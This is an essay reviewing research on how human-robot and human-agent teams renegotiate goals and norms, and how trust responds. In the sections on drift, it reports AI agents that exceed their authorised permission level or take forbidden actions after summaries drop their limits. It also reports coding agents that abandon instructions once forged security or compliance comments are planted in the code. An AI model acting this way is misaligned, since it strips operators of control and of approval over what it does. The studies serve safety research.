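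Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy that states how valuable different outcomes are. The subordinate must either comply with the first four kinds or report that it can't, but a policy only requires it to do as well as it can by the stated values. If a policy values a survivor above a map, for example, a robot can abandon the map and still be complying, so it doesn't have to report the change. A team that delegates by policy should therefore also require the robot to announce any large change of plan.

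No set of terms covers everything. Football rule books do not usually forbid players to shoot their opponents, because players share many unstated rules. Miller calls this shared background a "backplane" and admits that encoding it for machines is hard. An easier safeguard is for the machine to question any order that would break one of the few background rules it has. For example, it could warn a pilot that a play will run the aircraft low on fuel.

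Work agreements are narrower than plays. In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) designed a formal version for disaster-response robots. Each agreement records what one party owes the other, what condition triggers that obligation, how long the agreement lasts, and whether the parties have accepted it. They implemented it in the TRADR robot project and report that it produced the adaptive team behaviour they wanted.

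Over a long operation, the most important parts of an agreement between a robot and its operator are how long it lasts and who has accepted it. If a robot has agreed with the evening operator that, until midnight, it will ask before entering a stairwell, that duty cannot become a rule for the next crew or disappear without anyone being told. The new operator has to accept it, change it or drop it.

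### Systems that choose new goals themselves

In the arrangements described so far, people give the system its goals. Some systems can also select new goals themselves, which AI researchers call goal reasoning. In a common form, the system predicts what it should observe if its plan is working. When it observes something else, it looks for an explanation, uses it to form a possible new goal, and decides whether that goal should replace, delay or join the old ones. If the rescue robot expected a cool corridor but measured a rising temperature, it might infer that there is a fire below and adopt the goal of locating it.

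Letting a system change its own goals is most useful where people can't respond in time. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. NASA's *Curiosity* rover therefore carries software that can choose rocks for its laser instrument without waiting for instructions from Earth. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, which operated until 2017, searched its own images for events such as volcanic eruptions and could change its schedule to look again.

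In both cases, the software selected targets within priorities that scientists had already set, so these missions provide little evidence about whether a machine should set the priorities. A bad choice also usually meant only a wasted observation. A search robot that had lost its radio link could follow the same procedure, but a wrong explanation might send it away from a survivor with nobody there to object. It should at least record its explanation and report the change as soon as the link returns.

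### Permissions that widen by habit

A crew can change a norm by announcing it, as when the commander tells the robot to stop describing empty rooms. Norms also change without anyone deciding to change them. For example, a robot is waiting at a staircase shortly before the midnight shift change, and the operator, who is on the phone, says, "Just go." She means only this staircase, but the robot's software records a permission for stairs of this type. The next operator sees the robot climb without asking and assumes that this is how the team works. By two o'clock the robot is choosing which stairs to climb on its own, and nobody on the crew knows who gave it permission.

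How far a system may go is a separate question from what it is working on. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. An agent may prepare material without presenting it, suggest an action for review, or take the action without further confirmation. The right level differs between tasks and shifts with experience. In one example, a developer lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application itself. If repeated errors lead the developer to start reviewing test edits too, the permission has narrowed, again without any announcement.

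People seem to care about these limits even when the work is good. In a study of hypothetical scenarios with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after an agent once went further than the person wanted, even though the result was correct. Trust did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the level the person preferred. People may react differently when an agent oversteps in their own work, but the finding is a reason not to treat a good outcome as permission to do the same again.

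More capable agents do not reliably stay within their limits. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of language model and supporting software with simulated users over several simulated days. Scores for doing useful work correlated only weakly (0.34) with scores for stopping at the level the user preferred, so differences in capability accounted for about 12% of the variation in keeping to the limit.

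A team can let a system's permissions widen without losing track of them by giving each one an owner, a scope and an expiry time, as in a work agreement. For example, if an operator told a robot to "just go" at a staircase, the permission would belong to that operator, cover only those stairs and expire at midnight.

### Telling renegotiation from drift

The robot that climbs stairs without asking is doing what its software permits, but nobody agreed to the change. Renegotiation differs from drift because it involves agreement, which an observer can't detect from behaviour alone. Experiments on language-model agents help distinguish the two because researchers know exactly what the agent was told and when.

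An agent can lose its limits while keeping its goal. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, so during long tasks its software replaces the older history with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary describes progress but omits prohibitions. Five models did simulated jobs such as sorting email or coordinating calendars. The researchers varied whether the job was urgent, whether the limits were still in the agent's text, and whether the software offered a forbidden action, such as deleting messages. Every job could be completed by permitted means.

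Neither missing limits nor a forbidden option led to many violations on its own. Together, they led agents to take unauthorised action in up to 55% of runs across the first six kinds of work, and in 62% across ten others. Restoring the limits reduced the rate in those ten to zero. In a comparison across four kinds of work, the violation rate was 87% when a summary omitted the limits and zero when it included them.

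Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, so these rates measure what agents do after a bad summary, not how often summaries are bad. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) provides some evidence on how often summaries lose constraints, from an experiment that gave a model a project with 20 constraints and repeatedly summarised the conversation. After three rounds, the model had kept 46% of the constraints and lost 53%. It carried on with default choices without reporting any uncertainty about the missing ones.

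*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites findings that prohibitions fade faster than requirements, and that summaries drop instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build. A robot's summary could therefore keep the instruction to map every floor but lose the instruction to ask about stairs. Its crew could check that it was still pursuing the right goal and not notice the missing instruction. The obvious remedy is to store limits outside the summary and reinsert them each time the record is summarized. Blocking the forbidden action also helps, since Ying and colleagues recorded no violations when the software did not offer that action.

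An agent can also keep acting partly on an old goal after a legitimate change. The *Technical Report* of 2025 separates drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell stocks bought for an earlier purpose. Its best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some extent. Menon and colleagues later had newer models take over a portfolio after the goal had changed from temporarily cutting emissions to making a profit. In the longer version of the test, most models recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old environmental stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently completed the switch within ten steps. Similarly, the rescue robot might go back to mapping after the woman is safe but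 keep half its battery in reserve for escorting her.

A third source of drift is an argument that the agent finds in its surroundings. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one standing instruction. In one version, the instruction was to save time by skipping a repeated identity check, but comments in the code gave security reasons for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was deliberately breaking it in all ten runs. The model showed no comparable drift when the instruction was to favour security and the comments gave reasons to favour speed. The agents generally gave way more easily when the comments gave security or privacy reasons, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and exported personal records without anonymising them.

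Some of those comments looked like proposals from people entitled to make them. One was a security review signed by a named colleague, and another was a compliance notice that cited the legal department. A conscientious programmer who found such a notice would take it seriously and ask which instruction applied. An agent that adopts the new rule without asking acts without approval from anyone with authority. Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to edit the code could invent a security concern to make the agent ignore legitimate instructions. Their results show that this can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work, because the study used ten runs per condition and deliberately artificial either-or choices.

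Whether a change counts as drift can therefore depend on who asked for it. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the operator's standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the operator's goal in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did not. Menon and colleagues count this as a failure because they rank the operator's instructions above the user's. In a team where the user was entitled to redirect the work, the Gemini and Claude models would have passed and the GPT models would have failed.

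In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to a contrary goal that arrived in a message, but in another test it missed a new goal that researchers had written into its standing instructions without announcing it. The tests also differed in other ways, including how much history the model had already built up, so they don't show whether the announcement made the difference. Still, anyone who changes an agent's goal should say so in the conversation and check that the agent has understood.

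### Who may change the goal

The main argument for letting only people change goals is about responsibility. Miller argues that a supervisor who is responsible for the outcome must keep a matching level of authority. If the robot could switch from mapping to escorting on its own judgement, the commander would have to answer for a decision she hadn't made. Webb and Hunt reach the same conclusion on moral grounds. The drift experiments add a practical reason, because a robot that has changed its goal wisely looks much like one that has drifted to anyone watching from outside. If only people may change goals, the crew can treat every unexplained change as a fault and act at once.

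Formal authority to change a system's goals is not enough if the system ignores it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold a goal firmly under pressure may also be harder to correct. If nobody could persuade a robot to drop its goal, it would be safe from forged messages, but a commander who changed her mind could not redirect it.

But the commander may be wrong, because she lacks the robot's readings. If she ordered the robot to send people along a gas-filled corridor, obeying would lead them into an explosion. Chiou and Lee add that complete control is unattainable in open environments, and suggest that a machine could report how certain it is that its actions serve the commander's goals.

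Much of the disagreement over who may change goals disappears once we separate proposing, refusing and replacing them. Few people have reason to object to a robot that proposes a change and attaches its gas readings, as long as it doesn't do so too often. But when people can be reached, only they should replace the goal, because replacing it determines whose interests come first.

Refusing an order is a harder case. Miller's subordinates must report orders they cannot carry out. He does not hold them responsible for detecting mistaken orders, though he thinks it would help if they did. A robot should be able to decline an order that breaks a limit the team has already accepted, such as an order to lead a person through explosive gas, and it should say which limit the order breaks. Suppose instead that the engineer hears voices in the east wing and the commander orders the robot to leave the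 woman and go there. If the robot refuses because its planner gives more weight to the survivor in view, it has replaced the commander's ranking with its own. The National Academies committee notes that a truly autonomous agent could presumably always violate its orders in this way. In this case, the robot should object once, give its reasons, and then go.

A robot should never refuse an order to stop, but the team has to define what stopping means. If a robot obeys by halting halfway down a staircase with a frightened person behind it, it makes things worse, so the team could define "stop" as continuing to the next landing and halting there.

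Reserving the decision for people also doesn't specify which people should make it. The operator and the commander may disagree, and the woman can refuse to follow a robot through the dark whatever anyone has authorised. If the radio fails before the commander answers, the robot can't avoid the choice by waiting, because the gas is rising and its battery is running down. If the brief at six in the evening had included a sentence on which goal came first, the robot could have followed that.

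## Does changing the goals strengthen or weaken trust?

Suppose the commander and the robot agree at one in the morning that the woman takes priority over the map. The crew then spends the rest of the night working with a robot whose priorities have changed, which could raise or lower their trust in it.

Researchers who see trust as a working relationship would expect it to rise. The robot has shown responsivity by adapting to what the crew now wants, and the crew can expect it to adapt again. The opposite prediction is that trust will fall because the robot has become less predictable. Over seven hours, the evening crew learned what the robot does at a fork or a closed door when it puts the map first, so now that its goal has changed, they can't tell as easily what it will do next.

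Both predictions could be right. A change of goal may bring the robot closer to what people want but also make it harder to predict. The net effect on trust would then depend on how far the robot's goals were from theirs to begin with. A robot that already shared the crew's priorities would gain little by adapting and could still lose some of their trust.

### How a robot can learn what a person values

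The most direct tests use a simulated search of a town, described in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). A person goes from site to site looking for gunmen. At each site, a drone estimates the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle first or going in without it. The person decides whether to take the advice. The vehicle protects the person but takes about 15 seconds to deploy.

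The person and the robot each give one weight to health and another to time, and the two weights add up to 1. The robot can't see the person's weights, so it estimates them from the advice the person accepts and rejects, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the chance of the person accepting its advice is:

t + (1 − t)·q

Here t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway. The robot therefore predicts that people who trust it will accept its advice whatever their values, while people who distrust it will choose mostly by their own values.

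For example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person giving health a weight of 0.8 or 0.3, and it advises going in unprotected where the chance of a gunman is 70%. With a trust of 0.5 and the costs in Bhat and colleagues' simulation, a person with the higher weight would reject this advice 49% of the time, and a person with the lower weight 0.4% of the time. One rejection therefore raises the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 99%, but one acceptance lowers it only to 34%, because the person may have accepted out of trust.

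When people's priorities change during a mission, those who trust the robot give it less of the evidence it needs to adapt. At a trust of 0.9, a person who had come to care mostly about health would reject only about one in ten recommendations to go in unprotected. The robot might have to wait ten sites for a clear sign of the change, and the person would be in danger at most of them.

### When matching the person's values lowers trust

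Bhat and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose trust changed according to Guo and Yang's model. A recommendation counted as a success if, judged by the person's own weights, it turned out at least as well as the alternative would have. When they paired a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, trust at the end of the mission could be very low. The mismatch affected trust much more when 70% of sites had threats than when 30% did.

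They then compared a robot that adopted the person's estimated weights with one that always gave health and time equal weight. In the simulation, deploying the vehicle always took 10 units of time, while people who went without it lost 10 units of health only if there was a threat. With equal weights, going without it therefore always had the lower expected loss. People who cared less about health than time also preferred going without it, and they trusted both robots about equally. People who cared more about health lost trust in the fixed robot, especially when threats were common, but kept trusting the adaptive one.

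Adopting a person's values did not always earn the robot trust. When both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, trust was generally low. A simpler case without the drone's scans shows why. Suppose the person gives health a weight of 0.8 and time 0.2, while the robot's own weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Each loss carries a penalty of 10, each success adds 20 to the evidence for the robot, and each failure adds 50 to the evidence against it.

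The robot's own weights give protection a penalty of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and going without it a penalty of at most 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot always advises going without. The person's weights give protection a penalty of 2, and going without it a penalty of 8 if there is a threat and 0 if there isn't. A robot that adopted the person's weights would advise protection whenever threats were present at more than a quarter of sites.

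When 70% of sites have threats, advice to go without protection is right 30% of the time, and trust settles at 0.3 × 20/(0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50) = 6/41, or about 0.15. Advice to use protection is right 70% of the time, and trust settles at 14/29, or about 0.48. When 30% of sites have threats, the two trust values swap.

| Sites with a threat | Long-run trust if the robot uses its own weights | Long-run trust if it uses the person's weights | Cost to the person over 40 sites, own weights | Cost to the person over 40 sites, person's weights |
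|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.48 | 224 | 80 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 96 | 80 |

In the bottom row, the cautious robot gives better advice by the person's own values but earns less trust. The vehicle turns out to be unnecessary at 28 of the 40 sites, and the person counts each of those as a failure. The 12 sites where it prevented an injury can't make up for them, because the model bases trust on how often advice was wrong, not on how much was at stake. If the person added up avoidable losses instead, unneeded protection would account for 28 × 2 = 56 units and going without protection for 12 × 6 = 72, so the cautious robot would do better. With these weights, the robot that gives better advice earns less trust whenever threats are present at between 25% and 50% of sites.

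A change of goal can lower trust even when the robot does what the person wanted. If the commander told the rescue robot to put safety first, it would spend more of the night on detours round floors that turned out to be sound. A commander who judged it by outcomes would think it had got worse. The robot could give the odds with its advice, such as "three floors in ten like this one collapse", so that a detour round a sound floor didn't look like a mistake.

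Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between a robot's values and those of a very cautious person. That might raise trust, but in the example it would mean giving the person advice that was worse by their own standards.

### Two experiments with people

Real people might not judge advice as the model assumes. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with University of Michigan students, 30 in one and 24 in the other. Each student completed three 40-site missions, each with a different adviser, in varying order. The "non-learner" assumed that the student shared its values. The "non-adaptive learner" estimated the student's values and used the estimate to predict the student's trust and behaviour, but kept pursuing its own values. The "adaptive learner" adopted the values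 it had estimated. After each site, students rated their trust on a slider.

In the experiment with 30 students, the researchers gave the robot a good initial estimate of what similar people valued, based on data from an earlier study. In the experiment with 24, the robot started by treating every possible weight as equally likely.

| Average result | Good starting estimate, non-learner | Good starting estimate, adaptive | No starting estimate, non-learner | No starting estimate, adaptive |
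|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 61 | 56 | 46 | 52 |

When there was no good starting estimate, trust after the last site was 0.31 higher with the adaptive robot than with the non-learner, a gap of about one standard deviation. People also followed the adaptive robot's advice more often and reported a lower workload. The apparent gain in team performance was not statistically significant, probably because people had enough information to make good decisions without the robot.

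The non-adaptive learner learned what people valued but still pursued its own goals. Average trust in it was 0.45, hardly higher than for the non-learner. This suggests that if a robot learned that the rescue crew wanted the woman brought down first but went on mapping, the crew would trust it hardly any more than if it had never learned what they wanted.

When the robot began with a good starting estimate, adaptation did not raise trust, and people reported a lower intention to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people may have found its small adjustments unpredictable, which would support the second of the rival predictions. But the evidence is weak. Only one of the seven measures differed significantly between the robots, and seven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 30% of the time. The study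 also did not measure how well people could predict the robot, and people followed 36 of 40 recommendations in both cases.

Together, the experiments suggest that people cared more about whether the robot's priorities matched their own than about whether it adapted. If people valued adaptation in itself, it should have raised trust in both experiments. The non-learning robot with a good starting estimate also earned more trust (0.73) than the adaptive robot that started without one (0.65), though this compares different groups of students.

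The robot could easily have started with a better estimate of what participants wanted. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time. The researchers used the answers to score the team's performance, but the robot that lacked an estimate had to work out the same preference from one decision after another, which was slower than asking.

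The earlier paper *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for 12 students. These students seem to be the first half of the 24, so the results are not independent confirmation. The paper also explains that the non-adapting robots took their fixed weights from the same uniform starting estimate, which weights health and time equally. Most people care more about health in this task, so those robots were bound to give many of them advice they disliked.

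The experimenters also never asked participants to change priorities mid-mission or told them which kind of robot they were working with. Only the robot's estimate of each participant's existing preference changed. The results therefore show that correcting a mismatch helps, but they provide little evidence about how trust responds when a team deliberately gives up one goal for another.

### Correct results and a broken norm

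A team can also change how it works while its goals stay the same. In their study of proactive agents, Oh and colleagues separated the effect of breaking a norm from that of poor results. Thirty students and professionals read four logs, each covering a simulated week in which an agent helped someone with study sessions, groceries, deliveries or a workshop. The agent's work was correct in every log, but the logs differed in whether it followed the user's stated preference for asking first or acting on its own.

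In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent on Day 1 to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a 15-minute review session and waits for approval. On Day 4, it adds a session and a reminder without confirmation and reports them afterwards. The session falls in a free slot and covers the right material.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after reading up to Days 2, 4 and 7. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting the user's wish, and rose by 1.27 when an agent that had gone against the wish went back to respecting it. When an agent respected the wish, went against it and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant explained that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier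 behavior."

A model that counted only completed tasks would have predicted a slight rise in trust, because every task succeeded. Its defenders could count each broken norm as a failure, and the model would then fit the larger effect of breaches well. But they would have to know each user's norm before scoring anything, because the same behaviour can count as a success with one user and a failure with another. Going ahead without asking broke the norm for users who wanted to approve each action, while asking broke it for users who had told the agent to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it kept asking.

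Participants treated acting without the approval a user wanted as more serious than asking an unnecessary question. In separate comparisons, they chose between an agent that respected the user's wish but did slightly incomplete work and one that ignored the wish but did complete work. They chose the respectful agent 68% of the time when the user wanted to approve each action, but only 15% of the time when the user had delegated the task fully, so most would accept an unnecessary question to get better work. In other comparisons, where the agents' work was equally good, participants mostly preferred the one that respected the user's wish, even if they would personally have wanted the opposite. They seem to have judged the agents by what the user had asked for.

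The study probably exaggerates how strongly people would react in their own work. Participants read all the material in 40 to 60 minutes and had nothing at stake. In the language-class log, the user repeats the instruction on Day 3, immediately before the agent ignores it, and participants then answer a question about whether it was appropriate for the agent to ask or go ahead. Someone who noticed an extra calendar entry on a busy day might barely care.

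The logs also include no case where the agent and user agree to change a norm. For instance, the agent never asks whether it may add short review sessions without confirmation from now on. If the user said yes, the action that lowered trust on Day 4 would be something they had agreed to. The results show how much trust an agent can lose by changing a norm on its own. That makes asking first seem better, but the results don't show how people respond to being asked.

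### Choosing a partner with the same goals

Matching goals also affect whether people hand over a decision. In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Jessica Lee (2024) asked 132 people to imagine running a clinic that could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximize the total while keeping relationship points at least ten above profit points. For every point they fell short, the clinic would lose a tenth of its clients.

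After choosing their patients, participants saw the point totals of another solution and could adopt it in place of their own. They were told it came from either a person or an automated system, though Lee had prepared all the solutions herself. Half the solutions met both goals, and half missed the relationship target because they prioritized the wrong points. Of the 66 people offered a solution that met both goals, 39 adopted it, while none of the 66 offered one that missed the target did.

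The contrast doesn't show that people were judging their partner's goals. A solution that missed the target was also worse for the clinic, which would have lost clients, so people who cared only about the result would have rejected it too. To separate the two explanations, Lee would have needed a partner with different goals whose solution was just as good.

Twenty-seven people with matching partners turned down a solution that met both of the assigned goals. Across the whole experiment, 42 participants had set goals of their own, and 38 of those put the sickest patients first, which some saw as a moral duty in any healthcare setting. So a partner that shared the experimenter's goals did not necessarily share the participant's, and neither could detect the difference. In interviews, participants often said they would expect to discuss the reasoning with a human partner but rarely thought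 this possible with an automated one.

Each person made only one such decision, so the thesis shows only how goals affect the start of a collaboration. If the clinic had later changed its rules, a partner that matched at first might no longer have matched.

### Cars that adapt to their drivers

Drivers correct assistance systems all the time, and carmakers can learn from these corrections. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a system that controls a car's speed and learns from each correction. When the driver presses a pedal, the software records the new speeds and applies them from slightly earlier on the route, because people react late. It then averages them with the speeds it had planned, because people also tend to overcorrect, and the car drives at the averaged speeds on the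 next lap.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance spent an hour in a simulator, first with a fixed version of the system and then with the adaptive one. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. A correction was in force for 55% of the driving time with the fixed version and 23% with the adaptive one. Part of that drop occurred because the adaptive version kept a speed setting that drivers would otherwise have had to enter again on each lap. Everyone used the adaptive version second, so practice may also have helped.

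Schwager and colleagues did not measure trust, but the drivers' complaints are relevant to it. The most common complaint was that the car didn't indicate what it was doing. The display could show 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive version's choice of speeds, yet six were less satisfied with it overall, and several drivers said they preferred the fixed version mainly because of the lack of communication. For them, the car's behavior had moved closer to what they wanted but had also become harder to understand, which mattered more.

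The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and drivers who made them found it irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues propose sorting corrections by their cause and learning only from those that a driver makes consistently. However, making a correction consistently doesn't establish that the driver has the authority to change the system's behavior. The original system never exceeded the speed limit, but a driver who always presses the accelerator at the same place could teach the adaptive system to speed there.

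Other driving research shows how easily a system could misread what people want. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some drivers preferred an automated style like their own. Most preferred one that kept a cautious distance from oncoming traffic, so a car that copied their manual driving would not have given them the style they wanted. The results also support an earlier idea that people like a style they believe resembles theirs, whether or not it does. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) found that preferences varied with the road situation, among other factors, so someone who brakes near a pedestrian may not want a gentler car on the motorway.

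Two studies connect adaptation with trust. Bhat and colleagues describe work by Natarajan and others in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adjusting to their changing preferences. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (2023), Yuni Lee, Dong and colleagues had 36 people drive with a car whose style was fixed, adapted to their stated preferences, or adapted to how much they trusted it after each event on the road. People preferred the version that responded to their trust and took over from it least often. But those who trusted the car more also preferred a more aggressive style, so trust and what people want from a system may each shape the other. A car that drove more aggressively as its driver's trust grew could satisfy the driver while increasing the risk.

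Drivers could instead set an automated car's driving style themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke cite earlier findings that people settle on stable preferences when they have an intuitive interface for adjusting the style. Drivers then know what they have changed, and the car doesn't have to infer why they pressed a pedal.

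### Inferred changes and open ones

Most of these systems adapted to what they inferred without telling the person what that was, so there was no renegotiation. Such a change can still make the system match the person better, and Bhat and colleagues' experiments suggest that a better match is often enough to raise trust. But the person has to discover the change from the system's behaviour, as the drivers in the simulator did.

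Changing goals openly should reduce this confusion, but it could also lower trust in ways that inference does not. To propose putting the woman first, the robot has to reveal that its current plan puts the map first, which may shock the commander. A robot that makes a new proposal every twenty minutes may seem indecisive. People may also approve a change without reading it and then be surprised when the robot acts on it.

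The closest test of an openly stated priority is Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, in which a robot turned down a player's request and told only half the players that it had to help someone else first. Trust recovered better among players who heard the reason. Their ratings of the robot's integrity, and of how far it acted as part of the team, also rose, while the other players' ratings fell. So people can think better of a robot's motives after it puts someone else's needs before theirs.

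But the robot announced its decision without negotiating it. The player couldn't say that the fire was about to reach a gas line, suggest that the robot come in ten seconds, or refuse. The game included only two steps of a proper change of goal, the trigger and the announcement, and it lasted about 20 minutes. There seems to be no published experiment in which people and an autonomous system openly renegotiate a goal and then keep working together for hours while researchers track their trust.

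### An experiment on open renegotiation

Such an experiment could use a simulated version of the building search. Each participant would supervise one robot for six hours, and the robot would have two goals, mapping floors and helping survivors. After two hours, news of rising gas would make helping survivors more urgent. After four hours, news that crews were about to enter would make mapping more urgent again.

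Researchers would assign participants to four groups. The robot would keep its original ranking all day in the first group, change it without saying so in the second, and announce the change and give its reason in the third. In the fourth, it would propose the change, and participants, who would have information the robot lacked, could accept, amend or refuse it.

The groups would be hard to compare if negotiation also led to better decisions. The researchers could match each negotiating participant with one person from the silent group and one from the announcement group, whose robots would make the same changes at the same times. All three people would see the same behaviour and differ only in what they had been told and whether they had a say. Some would get a change they didn't want, so everyone would also rank the goals by their own preferences every half hour.

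At the same times, participants would rate how much they trusted the robot to map, to consult them and to help survivors. They would also predict what it would do in three short scenes, so the study would measure predictability directly instead of only using it to explain the results afterward.

If people care only about whether the robot's priorities match theirs, trust should be equal in the three groups whose robots changed, as long as the match is equally good. If trust falls because the robot becomes less predictable, the silent group should lose the most trust after each change, and people who predict the robot's behavior worst should lose more than the rest. Announcing the change should then preserve trust as well as negotiating it. If having a say matters, the negotiating group should trust the robot more than the announcement group, even when people in both groups predict its behavior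 equally well. The second change would show whether people get used to renegotiation or tire of it.

Higher trust would not be a good result if people had simply become easier to persuade. To test for this, the robot should propose, announce or silently make one change in the fifth hour that the participant's own information shows to be a mistake. If the negotiating group trusted the robot most and approved the mistake, its trust would have grown but become less well calibrated.

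With about 40 people per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups on a 100-point scale. This assumes that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.6 with ratings taken before the first change. Four groups would require 160 people and 960 hours of supervised work, compared with less than 13 hours of play in the firefighting study.
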